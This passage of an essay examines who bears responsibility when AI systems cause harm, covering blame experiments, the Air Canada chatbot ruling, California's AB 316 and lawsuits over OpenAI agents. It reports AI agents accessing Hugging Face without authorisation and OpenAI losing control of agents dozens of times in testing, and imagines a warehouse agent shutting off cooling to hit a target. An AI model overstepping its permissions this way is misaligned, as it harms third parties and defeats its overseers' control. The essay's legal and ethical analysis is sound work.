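Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of it. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues feared that the public would therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars. In the Tempe crash, both the operator and the software had failed, and prosecutors charged only the operator.

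A company can create a crumple zone by requiring human approval. In the Wharton study, 48 per cent of the managers said that a person had to approve what their AI did before it took effect, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh. Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of companies let agents act autonomously. Approval is a real safeguard only if the person has the time and information to refuse. A clerk who has to approve 400 refunds in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each, so she will approve some bad ones under her own name.

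A software executive quoted in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)* says that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". This is a good rule for the clerk's case. She should answer for a refund she approved carelessly when she had time to examine it, while whoever set the target of 400 should answer for mistakes no clerk could catch at that speed.

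### The ethics sink

Blame can also move from people to the machine. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) uses the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost because an organisation uses an AI system whose moral status people dispute.

Suppose a benefits office wrongly stops a man's disability payments. The clerk tells him that the system made the decision. Her manager says that the system is more consistent than the staff, and the vendor says that the office chose to rely on it. If they all talk as though the system had decided, they seem to have found someone to take responsibility, and nobody looks any further. But the system cannot sincerely apologise, pay the man back or lose its job. Talking this way hides whichever of these people was to blame or, if none of them was, a responsibility gap.

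Schmitz and Bryson explain why this is especially damaging in a public office. Officials who follow the rules carry little blame for the results, because they answer to superiors, who answer to elected politicians. This works only if everyone in the chain responds to rewards and penalties, as people do because they care about their time, income and rank. If an official passes a decision to software and nobody above her answers for the software, the person affected cannot vote out anyone responsible for the decision.

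Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI makes such sinks inevitable. People create them through choices about the technology and the office that uses it. Software does not necessarily keep the records an investigator needs or prevent people from altering them. If officials believe that AI can never be held to account, they may not ask for such records when they buy it, and their belief will then come true. Schmitz and Bryson recommend that public offices keep clear lines of human accountability, make sure staff can check whether the system is working, and use AI only where it does not make the office less legitimate or less able to serve the public in the long run.

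Joo's separate ratings suggest that people who blame a machine do not automatically excuse its company. An ethics sink may therefore depend less on what the public believes about machines than on whether the office gives the man anyone else to complain to.

Employees can also blame machines, possibly at their employer's expense. Business Fundas' *Sorry, the Bot Messed Up* describes research at a Chinese maker of bathroom fittings, where a chatbot takes over a customer's conversation if the human agent doesn't reply within two seconds. The agent can then blame the chatbot for a wrong delivery date. The researchers expected customers to like such an agent better but to become less willing to buy from the company again, because customers tend to hold firms responsible for the tools they choose.

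### Why people see agents in machines

People ascribe motives to very simple things. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a short film of moving geometric shapes, and nearly all described the shapes as characters with aims. People react this way more strongly to robots that have faces or respond to speech. The engineer Cynthia Breazeal wrote that people treated her robot Kismet as if it had thoughts and feelings, and that she aimed to make it believable rather than realistic.

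In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues tried to measure how readily people attribute mental states to robots. They showed 106 people series of pictures of a child-sized robot called iCub. For each series, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation of the robot's behaviour and one that mentioned its thoughts or wishes. The average was about 41 on a scale from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental), so people leaned slightly towards the mechanical explanation but often accepted the mental one.

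Such studies show when people take the intentional stance, which is useful to robot designers. But as Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke argue, they reveal more about the person who ascribes the intention than about the machine. People can also say that a robot "wants" a ball without believing it has wishes, just as they say a car doesn't want to start.

For a realist about agency, the slider ratings are no evidence that iCub is an agent, since everyone could be wrong about its inner workings. They are not much better evidence for an interpretivist, because Dennett's test is how well an interpretation predicts behaviour, not how many people adopt it. To apply that test, researchers would have to ask one group to predict iCub's next movements from its supposed wishes and another to predict them from its mechanics, and compare their accuracy. If the second group did just as well with no more effort,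 an interpretivist would have no reason to call iCub an agent.

### Being blamed and deserving blame

The blame experiments also do not show that any machine deserves blame. People are often wrong about blame, as Elish's cases show, and they blame even simple machines such as office printers. If public blame were enough to make someone blameworthy, an operator with no real control would deserve the blame she received, and a moral crumple zone would not be unfair.

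On the normative view, blameworthiness depends on our practices, but we need good moral or practical reasons for holding someone responsible. These studies describe how people assign blame, which does not establish that they have good reasons for it. A participant who blames an AI more after reading about its hobby has not given such a reason, and probably would not defend the hobby as one.

In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) gives appearances a much larger role. He points out that we cannot look into other people's minds either. A court deciding whether a defendant acted freely can only consider how he behaved, reconstruct the crime and imagine itself in his place. Coeckelbergh argues that since we hold people responsible based on how they appear, we are justified in doing the same with machines, to the extent that they appear to be moral agents.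 He calls this "virtual" responsibility and leaves open what moral status machines really have.

He thinks virtual responsibility should lead only to virtual blame and punishment. Designers might build a robot to look unhappy when someone scolds it, but nobody should try to make it suffer. He is uneasy even about this, because a society that staged punishments for machines might become less humane. In 2009 he thought that no existing robot appeared to be a moral agent, so people should blame users and designers unless those users and designers could show they were not responsible. Today's chatbots discuss right and wrong and apologise for their errors, so they may already appear to some users to be moral agents.

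Coeckelbergh is right that we have to rely on what we can observe, but appearances are still only evidence of agency. Suppose a chatbot apologises movingly for losing a customer's booking, and the customer then learns that it plays the same recording after every error. The apology sounds the same, but she will stop treating it as remorse. Coeckelbergh accepts that some perceptions are more adequate than others. If "more adequate" means closer to the truth about the chatbot, then the truth matters. If it means only a better fit with everything else we can observe, that includes the engineers' records of how they made the recording.

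His comparison with the theatre raises the same difficulty. He says that we judge actors by whether they appear to have their characters' feelings, without asking whether they really have them. But we don't blame the actor who plays Macbeth for murder, because we know that someone else wrote the play and that nobody died.

The most serious problem with Coeckelbergh's view is that companies choose how their machines appear, as he himself observes. Suppose two banks use the same faulty program to assess loans, and both wrongly turn down the same woman. One bank sends a form letter, while the other has given the program a face, a name and a regretful voice. On Coeckelbergh's view, only the second program might be virtually responsible, yet the woman has the same claim on each bank to correct the decision. If a machine's virtual responsibility could reduce its maker's share, the second bank could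 escape some of the blame by making its program seem more human. Coeckelbergh could avoid this by adding that virtual responsibility never reduces anyone's real responsibility, but then his view would not help anyone decide who owes the woman a new assessment.

### What designers owe for appearances

Appearances matter morally in a different way, because they affect what people do. If the second bank's customers complain to the animated face instead of to the bank, fewer mistakes get corrected. The bank chose the face, so if it knows or should know that customers react this way, it meets the conditions of control and knowledge. It is then responsible for misdirecting the complaints, as well as for anything it did wrong in assessing the loan. If no reasonable test could have revealed the fault in the program, the bank would have an excuse for the fault, but it would still be responsible for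 making the fault harder to correct.

Designers are not responsible for everything people imagine about their products. A printer company that has done nothing to encourage people to blame the printer is not responsible when they do. But a vendor that advertises its software as a new colleague bears some responsibility, because it chose a word that, as ITPro points out, can imply that the software has judgement and responsibility of its own. If a customer then puts the software on its organisational chart, the customer is responsible for that decision.

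How much a company should do depends on the strength of the evidence and the drawbacks of the change. The experiment with ALEX-3 gives only weak evidence that the word "employee" makes managers careless, but writing "tool" instead has almost no drawbacks. Removing a chatbot's voice would need a better justification, because some customers cannot read a screen. The company could keep the voice and have the chatbot say, after every error, which department is responsible and how to reach it.

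Telling users that they are dealing with a machine is necessary, but it may not be enough. Joo's participants knew that they were judging AI systems, and those who saw more of a mind in a system still blamed it more. A company should therefore test its product before release. It could show some users a failure by the chatbot with its name and personality, and show others the same failure without them. It should then ask both groups whether each party, taken separately, ought to put the failure right, and where they would send a complaint, since the answers may differ. If the personality leads users to complain to a chatbot that cannot deal with complaints, the company can still change the design.

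Designers also have obligations to the operators who may take the blame. Before a company makes a clerk approve every refund, it should test her on as many cases as she will have at work, including some bad ones, and count how many of the bad ones she catches. If she misses most of them, the company should give her fewer cases or stop describing her approval as a safeguard. It also needs to record how long she had for each decision and what the system showed her, so that an investigator can tell whether she had a real chance to stop the mistake.

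## Laws against blaming the machine

On 11 November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page saying that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within 90 days, but got no refund.

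Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He replied that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, attributes the separate-entity argument to Air Canada, although it was Rivers's interpretation of the airline's position.

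The airline's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a full agent. "Servants" is an old legal word for employees, and employers are normally liable for what their employees tell customers at work. Air Canada could have escaped liability only if the chatbot had been more like an independent business that had given Moffatt bad advice.

Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for tickets that should have cost 979.48. Rivers awarded the difference of 650.88 dollars, plus 36.14 in interest and 125 in fees, for a total of 812.02.

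He reached this decision without knowing whether the chatbot was a language model or a list of scripted answers, because Air Canada had provided no information about it. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In an email reproduced in Daly (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Steve Hedley of University College Cork called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

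### California's AB 316

California has gone further and written a rule against blaming the machine into its civil law. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell proposed it as Assembly Bill 316, which passed in final votes of 38 to 0 in the Senate and 78 to 0 in the Assembly (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). In the press release *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, Krell's office presents the law as a way to encourage companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code and has three clauses.

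Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings. The definition does not mention beliefs or intentions, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that the system is an agent. An ordinary thermostat probably falls outside the definition because it infers nothing.

Clause (b) covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it applies to users as well as designers. If the plaintiff alleges that the AI harmed her, the defendant may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm. The clause does not specify whether AI can act autonomously.

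Clause (c) preserves the other defences, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation, the foreseeability of the harm, and the fault of "any other person or entity". The plaintiff still has to prove her case, since barring one defence does not make anyone liable.

A developer may not defend itself by saying that its agent chose to do something on its own, but it may say that no reasonable test would have revealed the danger. Often the second claim will be true because the first is. The law is still right to treat them differently because, as with the two heating systems for a nursery, whether a maker can be excused depends on whether its ignorance was unavoidable, not on whether its product is an agent.

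### The spoiled tulips

Suppose a florist in Sacramento keeps $60,000 worth of tulips in a refrigerated warehouse. The AI agent that runs the building turns off the cooling overnight to meet a target for saving electricity, and the tulips spoil. One company developed the agent, a second adapted it for warehouses, and the warehouse's owner used it. The florist sues all three for negligence.

The developer first says that the agent decided to turn off the cooling and that nobody told it to. Under clause (b), this is no defence for the developer or the other two. The developer then shows that the agent never turned off essential equipment in extensive tests, and that the manual included an instruction for customers to set a maximum temperature. This is evidence about foreseeability and other people's fault, so clause (c) allows it.

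The second company admits removing the temperature limit, but claims that a power cut later that night would have ruined the tulips anyway. The law also allows this argument about causation, but the florist produces records showing that the power stayed on. The warehouse's owner blames the other two, although its night guard ignored an alarm for three hours.

Suppose the jury assigns 10 per cent of the fault to the developer, 60 per cent to the second company and 30 per cent to the owner. If each pays its own share, they pay the florist 6,000, 36,000 and 18,000 dollars respectively. The jurors can agree on these figures even if they disagree about whether the agent really decided anything.

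If all three had taken reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the shutdown, the florist's negligence claim would probably fail. She would bear the whole loss, and AB 316 would not help her.

### Electronic persons

In a resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several options, including eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament added that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

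This proposal does not depend on robots having minds. Companies feel nothing, but lawmakers made them legal persons that can own property and be sued because this was useful. On the normative view of agency, lawmakers could treat robots the same way. An electronic person with its own fund or insurance could pay the florist even if no human was at fault.

More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields objected in an open letter in 2018. They thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do, and pointed out that a company has people who represent and direct it. Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. If the warehouse agent owned 10,000 dollars and nobody else was liable, the florist would recover only a sixth of her loss and the developer would keep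 its profits.

Lawmakers could require the agent to have a larger fund, but that money would have to come from the companies that made or used it. Requiring those companies to buy insurance would be simpler. In October 2020, the European Parliament itself said it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality.

Recognizing electronic persons could also weaken a law like California's. Clause (c) lets a defendant blame any other "person or entity", so if an AI agent became a legal person, its developer might try to blame the agent under that clause.

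Some American lawmakers want to treat AI systems as products. Their bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people bring product liability claims against AI companies, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. A company could then be liable for a defective agent in much the same way as for a defective heater.

### Terms that pass responsibility to the customer

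A company can also use its contracts to try to avoid paying. Air Canada relied partly on its terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant ones. Dickinson Wright reports that a large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. The florist never signed the developer's terms, so those terms would not stop her from suing the developer. But if the warehouse's owner had also promised in them to reimburse the developer for any claims, the developer might recover its 6,000 dollars from the owner.

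Such terms can be fair when they cover decisions that the customer controls, such as which equipment an agent may switch off. They are harder to defend when the fault lies in the agent's training, which the customer could not inspect or change. The Senate Judiciary Committee's copy of the *AI LEAD Act* includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

Even a fair contract transfers only the financial cost. An insurer does not become blameworthy by paying for a driver's crash, and neither does a customer by agreeing to pay for a developer's carelessness.

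### The lawsuits against OpenAI

At least one lawsuit has invoked AB 316. On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order against unauthorised access to computers, including by OpenAI's agents, but is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

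Clause (b) applies when AI has allegedly harmed the plaintiff, but Hugging Face is not a party to the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its own injury was the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work. OpenAI could argue that the law does not cover this kind of harm.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety, an argument he can make without deciding whether the agents acted.

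The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable, but only if enough of those incidents happened before July and the right people knew about them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. But if the problem was already well known in July, the attack was easier to foresee.

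The state wants penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation from each defendant, IBTimes UK reports in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe only 200,000 dollars, so a court order to improve safeguards could matter much more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand evidence from the other. So far, most of the evidence has come from OpenAI. As of 17 November 2026, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

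### Whose intention?

LASST also has to prove knowledge, because it says OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids anyone to "knowingly" access a computer, or cause someone to access it, without permission. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it does not prove that anyone at the company knew what the agents were doing.

The complaint seems to offer two ways to prove this. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that it alleges the agents accessed Hugging Face "knowingly", and that OpenAI's staff caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness roughly means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects.

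The first allegation raises the dispute about agency again. An interpretivist could say that the agents knew they had no permission, because some of them described the attack as unauthorised or unethical. A realist would want evidence that they had the right inner states. In law, a company can often be treated as knowing what its employees know, but Dickinson Wright notes that an influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument, not an agent. If OpenAI's agents are only instruments, OpenAI cannot disown what they do, but it is also hard to see how anything they know could count as OpenAI's knowledge.

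The second allegation avoids this problem but needs evidence about what people knew. Staff had seen warning signs, which may be enough to show that OpenAI was careless. LASST would need much more evidence to show that staff knew about the access or deliberately avoided finding out.

Federal law raises the same difficulty because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, requires intentional access. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Senate testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, who said that hacking laws are poorly suited to harm by autonomous agents. Ohm agreed that what the agents do is not independent of their creators, but a company can create the conditions for a break-in without intending one.

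Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It was still a bill when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. Liability would depend on what the developer knew and did, so a court would not have to examine the agent's mind.

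The rule for operators may be less clear. MeriTalk reports that it would apply to those who knowingly run an agent "that recklessly causes" damage. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so if the bill uses this wording, a court might have to decide whether a machine can consciously ignore a risk. In an earlier article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote of users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". That wording is better because it attributes the recklessness to the person.

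### Paying without being to blame

Hawley defends his bill with the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". This is a good principle for compensation, but it does not cover blame.

There are good reasons to make a company pay even when it is not to blame. If nobody could have foreseen that the warehouse agent would turn off the cooling, neither the developer nor the florist did anything wrong. But the developer can spread the cost across all its customers, and will have more reason to look for such faults if it has to pay for them. A legislature could therefore make the developer strictly liable, though AB 316 does not.

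A company can also deserve blame without owing anyone compensation. Suppose a developer sells an agent that it knows sometimes turns off the cooling, and by luck nothing spoils. The developer has behaved badly even though no florist has lost money.

Courts also need less proof to award damages than to imprison someone. Rivers only had to find it more likely than not that Air Canada had been careless, and he did not have to name the employee responsible. Imprisoning a particular person implies that she deserves punishment, so a court should first establish what she knew and intended.

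The bill's developer rule is therefore easier to justify as a basis for compensation than for prison. Murphy says it would force the heads of AI companies to develop responsibly or "face prison time". An executive who knows that an agent can hack and releases it without safeguards may deserve prison. Prison is much harder to justify for an executive who only had reason to know, unless her failure to find out was seriously negligent.

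## A robot vacuum and a chatbot: should designers aim at moral agency?

An ordinary robot vacuum sucks up beetles and spiders along with crumbs. In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) designed one that would stop when it found a ladybird in its path. Its sensors would look for something red or yellow with spots, and its software would compare the whole object with pictures of the insect, because other things, such as a slice of pizza, can also be red with spots. Using a decision tree, the robot could ignore a cat, which is too big to suck up, but would stop for a ladybird and tell the owner if necessary. The design later became a working machine, according to Robophilosophy's *The Robot Called HAPPY HEDGEHOG*, which describes a robot lawnmower that spares hedgehogs.

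Bendel attached numbered notes to the branches of the tree, giving moral, economic or safety reasons for them. The moral reason for stopping is that many people think it wrong to kill harmless animals. But the notes are for programmers and customers, and the robot doesn't use them. If an engineer replaced the moral reason with "ladybirds clog the filter", the robot would behave the same way. Its behaviour fits a moral reason that it doesn't consider, so few people would call it a moral agent.

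LADYBIRD's designer, Bendel, still gained something, though none of it depends on the robot being a moral agent. The notes made his moral assumptions explicit. He calls them "crude and simple", and customers who disagree with them can buy a different machine. LADYBIRD would suck up spiders because some people want that, although Bendel admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach. He also wanted to answer the objection that nobody can build a moral machine until everyone agrees on ethics. He argues that in a private home the robot can do what its owner would do. This is less convincing when the machine can harm somebody other than its owner, and the spider may be such a case even there.

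Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, use the philosopher James Moor's scale to classify machines by their moral agency. A kettle has moral effects because it can burn someone. A cash machine that always pays out the right amount is implicitly ethical, because its designers built honest behaviour into it. An explicitly ethical machine represents moral principles or values and applies them to new situations. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity to have thoughts about things.

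LADYBIRD is closest to the cash machine. Formosa and Ryan reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for explicitly ethical machines and full ethical agents, and mostly discuss the first group. Their standard is lower than Semler's, since a machine could apply a moral principle without understanding why it matters.

### When is a safe machine not enough?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make the best-known case against building artificial moral agents in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They examine the reasons researchers have given for building such machines and reject all of them. Formosa and Ryan reply to each objection.

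Some researchers say that artificial moral agents are inevitable because robots are entering hospitals, care homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can work in a moral setting without having a moral role. For example, an AI system called Corti analyses the speech and breathing of emergency callers to estimate whether someone is at risk of a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. A therapy dog also works among frail people, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Formosa and Ryan accept the distinction but point out that a human cannot always make the decision, because there is no time to consult one when, for instance, a self-driving car is about to crash.

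Another reason given for building moral machines is that they would do less harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this confuses ethics with safety. Engineers stopped lift doors from crushing people by adding a sensor, without giving the doors any capacity for moral reasoning. Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough in three kinds of case. A safe robot will not push someone into a river, but it may not rescue her if she falls in. A robotic triage nurse may have to choose which of two patients to treat. And a patient may refuse her medicine, in which case the safest course conflicts with her right to decide.

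These cases show that somebody has to make a moral judgement, but it need not be the machine. The rescue dispatcher chooses between two accidents by following a rule that a public authority can set in advance. Formosa and Ryan count a car as a simple artificial moral agent if it swerves towards the smaller number of pedestrians to maximise happiness. But engineers chose that aim, and the car only counts pedestrians. If the engineers had labelled the same number "insurance costs", the car would have swerved the same way, just as LADYBIRD would stop whatever the note said.

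The medicine case is better evidence for their view, because the right response depends on more details than a designer can list. A rule to remind the patient twice and then call a nurse is sensible for most people who refuse a tablet, but not for someone who is fasting before an operation or who decided last week to stop a treatment that was making her miserable. A machine that could weigh the danger of a missed dose against the patient's right to refuse would handle more of these cases well. Susan and Michael Anderson designed a robot called EthEl to do this. In most hospitals, though, the robot could also ask the nurse, so the need for moral judgement in the machine is greatest where nobody can foresee the conflict or step in.

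### Boxes, trust and moral skill

Designers can also keep an unpredictable machine away from moral problems. Nobody knows which move AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, will make next, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins see no danger because it can only play Go. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment" and gave the example of a dishwasher, which works inside a box and so cannot hit anybody with a plate. Formosa and Ryan object that a similar box for self-driving cars would mean special roads without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. People elsewhere would still face human drivers, who are more dangerous than self-driving cars, and inside the box one car could still break down in front of another.

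A general-purpose chatbot is even harder to restrict in advance, because its users can ask about anything. One person wants help with a cover letter and the next asks how to get her confused father to sign over his house. A list of forbidden topics would miss many harmful requests and block some innocent ones. This is a good reason to make a chatbot recognise moral considerations, but it does not by itself justify making the chatbot responsible for anything.

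Supporters also hope that people would trust moral machines more. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people should trust the algorithm, its designers or the development process, and note that it is odd to promise machines that are both unpredictable and trustworthy. Formosa and Ryan think that moral machines could either raise or lower trust. A weapon that can refuse to explode near a child is less predictable than an ordinary bomb. A care robot with moral principles might deceive a patient with dementia into taking her medicine, which would give her family a reason to trust it less.

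Giving machines moral judgement could also stop people from misusing them, but it is often unclear what counts as misuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a car that won't start if its driver has been drinking, which traps a woman who has had a few drinks and needs to escape a violent partner. Formosa and Ryan reply that this car has no moral judgement, and that a machine able to take her danger into account might do better. They are right about the car, but a machine that can make exceptions can also be fooled by a drunk driver who invents a violent partner. The designer would have to compare how often each mistake happens and how bad it is.

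The computer scientist James Gips suggested in 1994 that a robot could be a moral saint. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that we cannot call a machine morally better than people without a standard of moral truth, and that such a machine could cause people to lose their own moral skills. The first objection is too strong, because it would also prevent us from calling one person morally better than another. Formosa and Ryan add that a driver with half a second to react has no time to consider anything, whereas a car might. They take the loss of skill more seriously. It is a reason not to hand over much of our moral life to machines, though it hardly counts against building one in a laboratory. They also report the Andersons' claim that their program MedEthEx found a principle in experts' judgements that nobody had stated before. A designer can learn such a principle without selling the program.

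The two sides disagree less about policy than their papers' titles suggest. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that claim to have ethical skills, but would allow research. Formosa and Ryan want such machines only in some contexts, and agree that a toaster needs no ethics. A company could accept most of both positions by building the care robot with the judgement its work requires and not advertising it as moral. It would still have to tell the hospital how the robot handles a refusal, because a ban on the word "moral" would do harm if it led companies to hide what their machines do.

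### Deciding what place machines should have

Joanna Bryson thinks that we should not build moral agents at all. She defines a moral agent as whatever a society holds responsible, which comes close to the normative view. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (2026), she distinguishes agency from legal and moral agency. She describes experienced developers watching in horror as people give unvalidated systems control of their passwords and credit cards.

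She has long argued that no fact about AI determines its place in society. She similarly defines a moral patient as whatever a society considers itself responsible for protecting. People write the laws and build the machines, so they decide both how to treat AI systems and what kinds of systems will exist.

She allows that machines can take moral actions. This requires only that there is more than one option, that society considers one of them better, and that the machine can recognise the better one and act on it. A machine could therefore do the right thing every day, like a dog or a small child, without being a moral agent in her sense.

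She decides whether we should hold machines responsible by asking whether the resulting rules would be coherent and how much they would disrupt existing practices. She expects that holding machines responsible would do much harm and little good. A company could blame its automation for the decision to replace its workers, and politicians could blame a robot for needless deaths in war. She also thinks we should not build moral patients. Designers can back up a machine's memory and leave out suffering and the desire for status, so they never need to build a machine that people would owe anything to.

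Bryson's view is more persuasive about moral agents than about moral patients. A society has some choice about whom it holds responsible. For example, it sets the age at which children become liable for crimes. But if a moral patient is whatever a society agrees to protect, then enslaved people were not moral patients in societies that refused to protect them. Bryson can say that abolishing slavery made those societies more egalitarian, but most people want to make the stronger claim that slavery wronged the enslaved whatever their society believed.

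Her advice also depends on designers knowing how to build machines that do not suffer. If a company accidentally made a system that suffered, deciding not to count the suffering would not solve the problem. A realist can accept her recommendation on the condition that someone checks whether the system suffers.

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, find the debate over the conditions for moral agency confused and "practically inert". They propose asking instead how far we should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility. Tollon, in *Artificial Systems*, similarly denies that agency is something in the world that we could discover. He thinks we ascribe agency because we care about responsibility, so we should ask what reasons we have for wanting a system to be an agent. He had taken a different approach in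 *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (2019), where he argued that some machines already are moral agents or soon will be, and that a machine might one day be responsible for something for which no human is.

It is often useful to ask why we want to know whether a system is a moral agent. Suppose a care robot is six hours late reminding a man to take his heart medicine, and he ends up in intensive care. His family ask whether the robot is a moral agent. If they want compensation, they need to know who sold it and who set it up. If they want to protect other patients, they need its records. If his daughter wants to know whether it makes sense to resent the robot, its capacities matter, and neither the contract nor the records will settle the question.

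We can also include a machine in some of our practices and not others. The hospital could require the robot to give its reasons for every reminder and let nurses correct it, but never accept its apology in place of one from the company. These decisions also depend on facts about the robot. Asking for its reasons is pointless if its explanations have nothing to do with what made it act. In a thesis, Stenseke proposes a theory that connects approaches based on capacities with approaches based on practices. It makes sense for a designer to start with the practice, work out which capacities a participant needs, and then test the machine for those.

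### Decisions for conscious people

Suppose a company built a genuine moral agent that felt nothing. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) argues that we should still sometimes prefer a human decision-maker. She rejects what she calls Indifference, the view that there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one. Indifference is tempting because we have no reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors, so preferring a human to an equally competent machine might look like prejudice in favour of our own species.

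Semler argues that some decisions require more than moral agency, though she does not claim that humans would make better decisions. Human agents are also moral patients and feel emotions, whereas the machines she imagines have at most something that works like an emotion. She thinks these differences matter in cases involving relationships and some forms of responsibility.

For example, a woman may have to decide whether doctors should stop her dying father's treatment. A machine that had read all his letters might predict his wishes more accurately than she could. But he may have wanted his daughter to decide because she loves him and will have to live with the decision. If so, handing the decision to the machine goes against his wishes, even if it reaches the same answer. The rescue dispatcher, by contrast, has no relationship with the people trapped in the two cars, who mainly want a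 rule that gives them a good chance of survival.

A criminal sentence is harder to classify. A defendant might reasonably want a judge who knows what it is like to fear prison and who could feel remorse about a mistake. But if a machine gave half as many unjust sentences as human judges do, many defendants would prefer the machine. Semler's argument is therefore strongest where the person affected cares who decides and loses little accuracy by having a human decide.

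Better moral reasoning would not make the machine suitable to make the daughter's decision, so a company should find out whether the people affected want a conscious decision-maker before it spends years trying to build an artificial one. It could instead build an adviser that tells the daughter what her father wrote and leaves the decision to her.

### Anthropic and Suleyman

Chatbot companies already have to decide how much like a moral agent their products should be. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to shape the values and character of its language model Claude, which it hopes will be a good, wise and virtuous agent. The document relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. For now, though, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical aims, because training may have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing.

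The constitution describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Anthropic says it could train Claude to deny being conscious or a moral patient, but that the evidence does not justify such confidence. The company says it is ultimately responsible for Claude and takes full responsibility for its own actions. It also admits that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure.

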